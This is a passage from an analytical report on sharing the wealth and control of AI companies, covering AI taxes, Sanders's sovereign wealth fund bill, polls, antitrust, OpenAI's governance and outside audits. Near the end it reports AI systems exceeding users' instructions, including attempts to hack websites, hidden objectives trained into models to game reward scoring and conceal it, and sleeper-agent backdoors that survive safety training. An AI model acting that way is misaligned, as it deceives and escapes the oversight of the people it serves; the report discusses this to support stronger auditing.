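In the middle column, wages fall by 15%, and workers are worse off even if the government gives them all the tax revenue. Albrecht points out that the flexibility that would let capital multiply so quickly in Trammell and Patel's future would also make the tax easier to avoid. If owners can't avoid the tax, as in the last column, workers can gain a lot.

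Real investors probably fall somewhere in between. Someone with more money than she could ever spend may keep saving even at a lower return. A progressive tax also spares small savers, who could replace some of the capital that large owners withdraw and so spread ownership. They might not save enough, or find equally good investments, to fill the gap, but Albrecht's calculation still fits a flat tax better than the progressive one he criticises.

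The objection weakens as wages become less important. If people earned nothing from work, a tax couldn't reduce their pay, though it would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel accept. The hard period is when owners already take most of the income but most people still depend on a wage. Albrecht expects that period to last for decades.

### Taxing AI use

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a sales tax on AI, which he called a "token tax". It would take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each paid use of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, a 3% tax would raise about $3.2 billion, or less than $10 for each American.

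A tax of $1 per million usage tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but 200% to one that costs 50 cents. It would therefore fall most heavily on the cheap models that people with little money use. It would also be hard to collect from a company running an open-weight model on its own machines.

A House bill introduced in August 2026 would put an excise tax on foundation models and cover companies that develop them or sell access to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026).

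The main objection to these taxes is that they fall on useful work whether or not anyone is making unusual profits. A hospital would pay the same rate as a trading firm, and a developer could owe the tax while losing money. In a round-up of American proposals, Leddy found that experts from across the political spectrum kept returning to neutrality, the principle that a tax code shouldn't favour one way of doing business over another. Some proposals would move towards neutrality by removing existing help for AI. For example, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to stop data-centre owners from immediately deducting the full cost of their equipment.

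None of this would change who directs the AI. A use tax could even favour the largest companies if they could afford it more easily than a new competitor.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. Under it, an AI developer would promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits it earned. Making the promise early costs little because nobody knows which company will earn those profits.

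Suppose a clause takes 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. A company with a $2 trillion profit would owe 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, or $160 billion, while one with a $1 trillion profit would owe nothing.

The main objection is that the promise is hardest to enforce when profits are largest, which is when it matters most. A company with $2 trillion of profit could afford years of litigation, move its income to another business or persuade a government to release it from the promise. OpenAI's history is a reason to worry. It once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. When it reorganised in 2025, long before any investor reached the cap, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake instead.

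A windfall clause also leaves the company's owners in command. They may even gain some influence if they choose who receives the money.

### An allowance of computing power

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a basic income might take the form of computing power. Everyone would get a share of what a future model could do, and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research.

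Unlike a cheque, a computing allowance gives people direct command over some AI labour. But if they can sell it, those who need money soon will, and a rich buyer can collect a million allowances, much as a large token holder collects votes. Banning sales would prevent that, but would leave people with something they might not need. The allowance could also lose value quickly if computing keeps getting cheaper. Whoever runs the data centres would still set the model's limits and could cut people off, so the allowance would need legal protection.

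### Half the stock of the AI companies

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious attempt so far to share both the income from AI companies and control of them when he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would require each large AI company to give the government enough new shares to own half the company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government for free, which would halve the portion of the company that each existing share represents.

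The levy would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment used in them, or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations, and only those operations would owe the levy.

Whenever an affected company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would also have to give the fund an equal number, although supporters call the proposal a one-time tax. Suppose the fund and the private owners each own half of a company worth $100 billion, and it raises $10 billion from new investors. The company would then be worth $110 billion, and the private side would own half of it, or $55 billion. The new investors would hold $10 billion of that, leaving the original private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before.

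Albrecht's objection depends on whether the levy applies to existing or new shares. A levy on existing shares falls on investment that has already happened, so it won't discourage investment as long as investors believe it won't be repeated. A levy on new shares, however, makes future investment more expensive. Companies could borrow instead of issuing shares, but that would be risky for developers that already owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that the plan would slow innovation.

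#### Votes and board seats

The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control through special stock. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share. If the two shares divided that class's votes equally, the fund would have half of all votes on general matters. The founders and every other shareholder would have to vote together to tie, and since some small shareholders never vote, the fund would usually win.

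A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

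The commission would have to pursue workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue its directors for putting these goals ahead of profit. The commission would publish its votes at least quarterly and could not use them to coordinate competing companies.

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, presented this power as the bill's first purpose. LPE Project, which publishes left-wing legal scholars, also argues that a tax paid in stock gives the public a say that a cash tax doesn't.

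#### What each person would get

The estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion comes from a press release by Senator Sanders' office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and isn't in the bill. If a $7 trillion fund paid out 4% a year, 340 million people would share $280 billion, or about $820 each. The bill allows 5%, which would be about $1,030 each before the fund's running costs.

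Congress would have to approve the spending every year, and could use it for health care, schools or housing instead of cheques. Either way, the money would help a poor family but wouldn't replace a wage.

It isn't clear where the cash would come from. To pay out $350 billion from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, since private owners would get the other half. Several of the companies lose money. The bill allows no payout that requires the fund to sell shares. If the commission sold 5% of the fund's shares every year anyway, the fund would be giving up control to provide income, and its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

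#### The bill's prospects

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it (FastDemocracy, *S 4825*, 2026). According to Roll Call (2026), it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but if the bill hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again. He would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

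### What the polls measured

The idea is popular, at least in outline. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight told 849 American adults that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and asked whether they supported or opposed this. In total, 69% supported it (21% strongly and 48% somewhat). Another 841 people got the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported it.

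Verasight assigned people to the two versions at random, so this is a fair test of his name's effect. The margin of error is 2.8 points for the full sample of 1,690 but about 5 points for a comparison of the two halves, so the difference may be due to chance. The gap was wider among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts their support at 59% without the name and 48% with it.

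The question left out the votes and board seats, the dilution of people's pension savings and every argument against the plan. It also had no "don't know" option, and most supporters chose "somewhat". Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a different poll from that month, which let people tick as many AI policies as they liked from a list. A tax-and-dividend idea was the most popular choice, but only 39.9% ticked it. Voters seem open to sharing AI wealth, but these answers don't show how they would react to a fight over a particular bill.

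### What the companies and the White House have offered

Altman proposed a tax payable in shares long before Sanders did. In a 2021 essay, he suggested that large companies hand over 2.5% of their market value every year, with the proceeds going to all adult citizens. After ten years, that would amount to about 22% of each company.

OpenAI's more recent plans are vaguer or smaller. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers reported talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, which would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation would presumably keep its right to appoint the board.

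Anthropic has also named a national fund with stakes in AI companies as a possible policy, but in October it announced a fund that it owns itself. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic would put 5% of its shares into this fund, and that its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each 50% rise is counted from the previous one, the company would have to become about 7.6 times as valuable for the fund to reach 15%.

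This fund could pay for large donations or give money directly to particular groups. Anthropic says the fund won't pay for lobbying or political campaigns, which removes one way of turning the company's income into influence, but the public would have no vote in the fund. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported in October that the companies hadn't settled who would choose the beneficiaries, and that Anthropic's plan still needed its stockholders' approval.

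Elon Musk advised Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public, then promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. At $146 a share, this would cost around $10.7 billion for about 73 million children. Each child would personally own a share, perhaps through Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children, but Musk would still control the company.

President Trump said in June that the public might become a partner in the AI companies. According to Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*, people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, and his administration was still working out how to arrange this. The administration has also been buying stakes in companies for the government. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals by late October 2026, worth around $30 billion, some of them made under untested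 legal authority. The largest technology stake is 9.9% of the chip maker Intel. The government may profit from those shares, but it has little say in how Intel is run because it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

| | Value of the shares | 4% a year, per American | Who would control the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $820 | A commission of seven |
| 5% of Anthropic | About $100 billion | $12 | Anthropic |
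| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $7 | Undecided |
| Government's Intel stake | $41 billion | $5 | The government, usually following Intel's board |
| Musk's pledge | $10.7 billion | $1 | The children or their guardians |

The voluntary offers would give away only a small part of the income and almost no control. Even if the two developers became ten times as valuable, the 5% stakes in them would together pay each American less than $200 a year. The value of the stakes would also depend on promises that the companies or the next administration might revise. As of late October, the government had carried out only one plan in the table, its purchase of Intel shares.

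### Norway and Alaska

Public funds for oil money have existed for decades, so their record is the best available guide to how an AI fund might work. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and doesn't own more than 10% of any listed company's voting shares. A 2001 guideline let the government spend about 4% of the fund a year, the expected return after inflation. In 2017 the government lowered this to 3%.

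Norway uses the money from its oil fund to pay for more than a fifth of the government's budget, rather than sending it directly to citizens. The fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, so 3% comes to more than $9,000 each a year, about eleven times what the Sanders fund would pay at 4%. Norway needed decades of oil income to build up that much, even though it has fewer people than many cities.

The central bank manages the fund under rules set by the finance ministry and parliament. A majority in parliament could change those rules, so the fund's main protection is broad agreement between the parties. Investing abroad also helps, because local companies can't lobby for its money.

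Norway's sovereign wealth fund spreads income but gives Norwegians little control over the companies it invests in. In 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but the package passed with more than three-quarters of the vote.

A 1976 amendment to Alaska's constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and nobody can spend the principal without another amendment. The legislature can spend the earnings, and since 1982 the state has paid part of them to every eligible resident in equal amounts.

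Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Other researchers found that the dividend reduced poverty, especially among Alaska Natives in rural areas. These results are encouraging for sharing income, but they concern payments of one or two thousand dollars to people who mostly still had jobs.

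The dividend has been popular, but that hasn't protected it from cuts. In 1999 more than 80% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that the old formula didn't bind him. The size of the payment has since depended on annual budget disputes: it was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

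Alaska's constitution protected the principal of the state's Permanent Fund much better than ordinary law protected the dividends paid to residents. The Sanders bill would also be an ordinary law, so a later Congress could cut the payments, change the commission or give the shares back.

### Would the public be buying into a bubble?

AI shares may be badly overpriced. Sanders responds, Newsday reports, that taxpayers wouldn't bear the losses if the shares fell. He is right that the fund would pay nothing for its shares, but existing shareholders would lose half of their stakes, and many of them are ordinary people saving for retirement.

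People could also come to rely on payments that then disappear. According to Schena (2026), public funds normally invest a government's surplus for long-term saving and economic stability. Norway's fund can survive the collapse of an industry because it holds small stakes in a wide range of assets. But the Sanders fund would own half of one industry, and its payouts would depend on share prices averaged over just one year. The government's Intel stake was worth as much as $61 billion in 2026, then fell to about $41 billion in a few weeks.

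Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. The Sanders bill prohibits its fund from bailing out a failing AI company. But if millions of voters depended on AI dividends, Congress would face pressure to rescue the companies with other money.

### Can a government regulate what it owns?

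Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership of AI companies would tie the public interest to their share prices. A government that gained when Nvidia's share price rose would have a reason to promote chip sales, relax rules and discourage competitors.

Governments already have some of this conflict because they tax profits. With a corporate tax of 21%, the American government gets up to $21 of every extra $100 a company earns. If it also owned half of the company, it would have a claim on about $60, so the temptation would be nearly three times as large.

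Norway shows that the conflict can arise even in a rich, honest democracy with small stakes in foreign companies. In November 2025, when the fund's ethical rules threatened its returns, parliament suspended the system for excluding companies under those rules while a commission reviewed them. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

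### From founders to officials

The Sanders bill would replace several groups of founders with one commission. Today an owner who gains control of Anthropic still has to compete with OpenAI. A party that gained control of the commission would have half the votes at both companies and at their chip suppliers. The rule against coordinating competitors would help only if somebody enforced it.

Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would seize property and create a new regulator for the industry. The limit of four commissioners from one party isn't much protection, because four is a majority of seven. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, it would also write all the lists and could choose friendly members for the other three seats. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has weakened several laws that stopped presidents from dismissing officials, so the commissioners'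 job security is doubtful too.

The commission would still be easier to remove than Anthropic's founders, because voters can replace the politicians who appoint it. But this depends on fair elections, and a commission with half of the votes at the leading AI companies might help a government tilt elections in its favor.

Giving the shares directly to citizens, as Musk recommends, would avoid a powerful commission. Russia did something similar in 1992, giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and dealers bought control. A government could forbid people to sell AI shares, but somebody would still have to organise 340 million small shareholders before they could outvote a founder.

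A fund could also take shares without votes, or hold a small stake in many industries as Norway's does. Either would be safer, but the fund would then share only income, not control. Schneier on Security instead proposes sharing control more directly by having governments build AI models for public use. Swiss universities released one, Apertus, in 2025 and opened its weights and training data to everyone. People could use such a model without permission from an AI company's founders or a commission. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, and to match them a government would have to pay for a great deal of computing power every year.

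## Legal limits on who commands AI systems

Lawmakers can limit an owner's control without taking her shares. They can block a merger, make a founder's extra votes expire, or require a second person to approve certain orders to a model. Unlike the Sanders bill, these limits don't give a commission half of the industry, but someone still has to enforce them.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
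|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Companies that merge or misuse market power | Competition agencies, rivals and customers, through the courts |
| Expiry of extra votes | Founders whose company's charter includes it | Shareholders, through the courts |
| Public-benefit duty | Directors | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Audit law | The developers it covers | The state |
| Embedded evaluators, White House accord | Companies that volunteered | Nobody, in law |
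| Rules trained into a model | Anyone who gives the model orders | The developer |
| Data bargaining | Companies that sign a contract | The people who supply the data |

### Competition law

Competition agencies can try to stop a merger or a contract that shuts out rivals. They have had few AI mergers to stop, because the big cloud companies gained influence over AI developers without buying them outright.

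Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes large stakes, rights to be consulted and, in some cases, exclusive terms. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder to change suppliers, but they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

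Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took 15 months to decide that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. Microsoft already had "material influence" over OpenAI, and the CMA found that this had not become control. The case closed in March 2025, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). In ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, a CMA director warns that the decision does not mean the partnership raises no concerns.

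The inquiry may still have had some effect, since the law firm Macfarlanes notes that important parts of the partnership changed while the inquiry was open. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing power and kept only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier if Microsoft declined. But OpenAI had its own reason to push for this change, because it wanted more computing power than Microsoft was providing.

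The remaining exclusive terms ended in April 2026, also by agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, would no longer be exclusive. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

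American courts and agencies have been slower. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), ChatGPT subscribers allege that Microsoft used its control of OpenAI's computing supply to keep prices high, at one point 100 to 200 times competitors' prices per usage token. *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge gave no sign at an April hearing of how he would rule. The FTC has been investigating Microsoft since 2024 and, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*, asked whether investing in OpenAI had led Microsoft to drop its own competing projects.

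In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini app. He had earlier ruled that Google illegally monopolised internet search. He restricted Gemini before it had become dominant, which is unusual in competition law.

The way companies arrange a deal can affect whether anyone reviews it. The chip designer Nvidia licensed technology from a smaller rival, Groq, and hired many of its engineers. Because this wasn't formally a purchase, nobody submitted it for antitrust review, according to PYMNTS. Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, for about $700 million, was below the European Union's usual threshold for review, but PYMNTS reports that the European Commission examined it after Italy's regulator raised concerns. The Commission approved it.

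Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, is a more important test of antitrust law. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* says the American and European reviews will probably focus on Nvidia's promise to keep the site open and neutral between chip makers. Regulators could make that promise a binding condition of the purchase. Without that condition, Nvidia could later favour models that run best on its own chips.

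Even strict enforcement of competition law would not change who commands each company. Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta doesn't break that law, and splitting Meta in two could leave him in control of both halves. Competition law mainly helps customers and developers by giving them alternatives.

### Expiry dates and public duties

A company's charter can make founders' extra votes expire after a fixed number of years. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends a limit of seven years. Groupon's founders lost their extra votes on schedule in 2016, five years after the company went public.

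Some evidence suggests that extra votes become more costly the longer they last. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies that had been public for at least seven years. Those whose extra votes never expired were valued significantly lower than those whose extra votes had an expiry date. This may be because founders who accept an expiry date run better companies, but the finding fits Ritter's figures, which show strong returns for dual-class technology companies in their first three years.

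Founders have little reason to accept an expiry date on their extra votes if investors will buy the shares without one. Governments that require one may lose listings to foreign stock exchanges. In 2021 Britain allowed dual-class companies into the top tier of the London market if the extra votes expired within five years. In 2024 it dropped the time limit for founders, hoping to attract more companies.

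Public-benefit duties are easier to adopt because they don't reduce anyone's voting power. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires their directors to consider the people the company affects as well as its shareholders. But only shareholders can sue to enforce these duties, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A customer who loses access to a model, or a town next to a data centre, cannot sue to enforce them.

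A controlling owner can also remove the duty. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024, a year after he founded it.

A foundation that appoints the directors can have more effect if it is willing to use that power. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes at the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. In October 2025, after a dispute over how far to change the board, the chairman and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chairman took over. The company kept its factories and patents. OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position when they tried to change their company's leadership.

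### OpenAI's charter under pressure

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The charter allowed this, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The crisis also put at risk a planned share sale from which many employees expected to make a lot of money.

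OpenAI announced Altman's return five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft then received a non-voting board seat, which it gave up in 2024.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company running without its staff. It also explained its decision badly, even to employees, so a better-prepared board might have succeeded. The staff's power to leave protected the chief executive in this case, but it has also restrained company leaders, as when Greg Brockman backed out of a political donation. If AI systems did most of the staff's work, a board would have less to fear from a walkout, but a chief executive who controlled those systems could ignore his dismissal for longer.

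The charter was more effective when public officials became involved. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, could have challenged this in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The two officials allowed the revised plan in October, with conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can also block a model's release. However, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so they were largely supervising themselves.

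Private lawsuits are a slower check. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it for betraying its charitable mission. A federal judge sent the case to a jury in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). She also let him pursue a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, MLex reported. By then, OpenAI's restructuring had been in effect for more than two months.

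### Outside inspection

Directors can't restrain a chief executive if they don't know how he is using the company's models. Outside inspectors could tell them or the public, but most inspection of AI companies is meant to prevent customer misuse and accidents.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which is typical, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these mainly as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by AI systems without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. That definition probably doesn't cover a chief executive who uses a model to rig a shareholder vote or quietly gain influence over officials. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, which may be more useful than the published plans against a company's own leaders.

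Illinois added audit duties in its 2026 law. A company can't cancel a legally required audit when the results become embarrassing, as it could if it had only promised one. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own safety plan will examine abuse by executives only if the plan covers it. The timing of inspections also matters. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites research showing that AI rules concentrate on the stages after a system is built, when its design is hard to change.

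#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, people from outside organisations who would work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's main concern was that AI was advancing faster than safety measures. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that AI could soon coordinate large numbers of agents across the internet.

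Embedded evaluators could still help check a company's leaders, because they might see how the company uses a model before anyone outside has it. To find a hidden loyalty in the model, they would need access to the training data and to records of who changed the model's instructions. They would also need the right to warn the public or the authorities without the company's permission. Otherwise executives could keep the findings secret or end the evaluators' access.

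#### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Ruberry (2026) calls it self-regulatory in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

A board committee could investigate a chief executive, but at Meta its members would be directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. An outside auditor has a similar problem if the managers it audits decide whether to rehire it.

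A day after the signing, news broke that the FTC was investigating the AI companies. The FTC can compel answers in this investigation, but Keith reports that it concerns risks to consumers, not the partnerships the agency studied earlier. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The FTC may only want to know what METR has learned, but an evaluator that depends on companies for access and can face demands from the government needs protection from both.

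### Rules built into the systems

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain orders, whoever gives them. Anthropic's published guidelines for its model Claude, called a constitution, tell Claude not to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has often stopped such attempts. Its tests for legitimacy are whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the people seeking it are acting openly.

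This would partly restore the protection that *AI-Enabled Coups* predicts automation will remove. But the developer enforces the rule and can train another model without it. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A rule that bound Anthropic's leaders would have to cover every powerful model the company uses, and outsiders would have to be able to check that it did.

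Training doesn't guarantee obedience either. Keith notes that AI companies have disclosed cases of their systems going beyond users' instructions, including attempts to hack other websites. A model may also fail to detect a seizure of power if someone divides the work into harmless-looking tasks. One agent could draft a contract, another list the officers at a base, and a third test a power station's software.

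80,000 Hours recommends testing the written guidelines as well as the models, by looking for ways someone could seize power without breaking the guidelines. It also suggests training AI systems to follow the law, which would help against an illegal coup but not against a group that had already changed the law in its favour.

#### Looking for hidden loyalties

Researchers have tested whether auditors can find a hidden aim that someone has trained into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's files and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, failed.

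These results support giving inspectors deep access, but a real conspirator would be harder to catch. The teams knew there was something to find, and nobody deleted the incriminating training data. A loyal model could also behave normally until it saw a secret signal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to hide it better.

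#### Approval by several people

A company could require several people to approve a consequential order, such as copying a model's files or changing the instructions of a million agents. Many DAOs protect their treasuries this way, and nuclear forces use a two-person rule to stop any single officer from launching a missile. But an American president can still order a launch alone, so an AI company's rule would have to bind its leader as well as its staff.

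The approvers also need to know what they are approving. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although several people had to sign each transfer from the wallet. The hackers had altered the software that displayed the transaction, so the signers thought it was routine. If an AI system summarises orders for the approvers, whoever controls that system could mislead all of them at once. The approvers' independence matters as much as their number, since five people whom the chief executive can dismiss may be no safer than one.

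### Bargaining over data

AI companies also need people outside them, because models train on information that journalists, scientists and artists produce and that users add to every day. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want these people to negotiate as groups over how AI companies may use that information.

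Vincent and colleagues argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. Publishing everything openly doesn't solve this, because a company with a data centre can do far more with a public archive than a student with a laptop can. Vincent and colleagues instead want trusted organisations to hold information for large groups of producers and release it on agreed terms.

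One person has almost no bargaining power. A reporter who withdraws her work from a collection by 10,000 similar reporters removes about 0.01% of it. If all of them withdraw together, the company using it may have to negotiate. Besides payment, they could demand reports on how the company uses their work, or a ban on certain uses, such as surveillance. Unlike a cash payment, such a contract would give outsiders some control over what owners may order AI systems to do.

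The main legal obstacle in the United States is competition law, because a court may treat thousands of independent writers who agree on a price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want the FTC and the Justice Department to say which joint ventures are allowed. They acknowledge in a footnote that organised labour could also become an unhealthy cartel.

There is no record yet of bargaining on the proposed scale. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. Authors won money by acting together, but they gained no say in what Claude does. Companies already have copies of many older works and can train on text that models produce, so groups with fresh or private information, such as hospitals, would have more bargaining power. To judge an offer, those groups need a way to estimate what their data adds to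 a model.

### Do strict rules favour incumbents or the state?

Rules can protect the companies they are supposed to restrain, because compliance costs take a larger share of small firms' revenue. An audit that cost $2 million would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million a year, but about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms, as California does by applying its strictest duties only to developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million. But a small team with a powerful model and little revenue might then avoid inspection.

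Vincent and colleagues also doubt that regulation alone will be enough, because AI companies have the political influence to weaken it and countries struggle to coordinate. That is a reason to add other checks, though one of them, data bargaining, would itself need help from regulators.

Rules also give officials more power over the companies. 80,000 Hours accepts that closer government oversight could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The danger is greater if one person controls the regulators. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. An agency that answers to the president could pursue his critics' companies and leave his allies' alone.

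In reply, 80,000 Hours favours measures that are hard for anyone to abuse, such as public reporting and audits for hidden loyalties. These would expose a model that secretly served either a president or its developer. It also suggests giving Congress and outside auditors access to the most capable models when a general release would be unsafe, and writing government contracts so that neither side gains too much influence.

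Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would likewise divide authority among several levels of government and institutions that can check each other. OpenAI's restructuring somewhat supports this idea, since two state officials obtained conditions that federal regulators had not. But a company that must satisfy fifty states needs a large legal department, which OpenAI can afford more easily than a new competitor.
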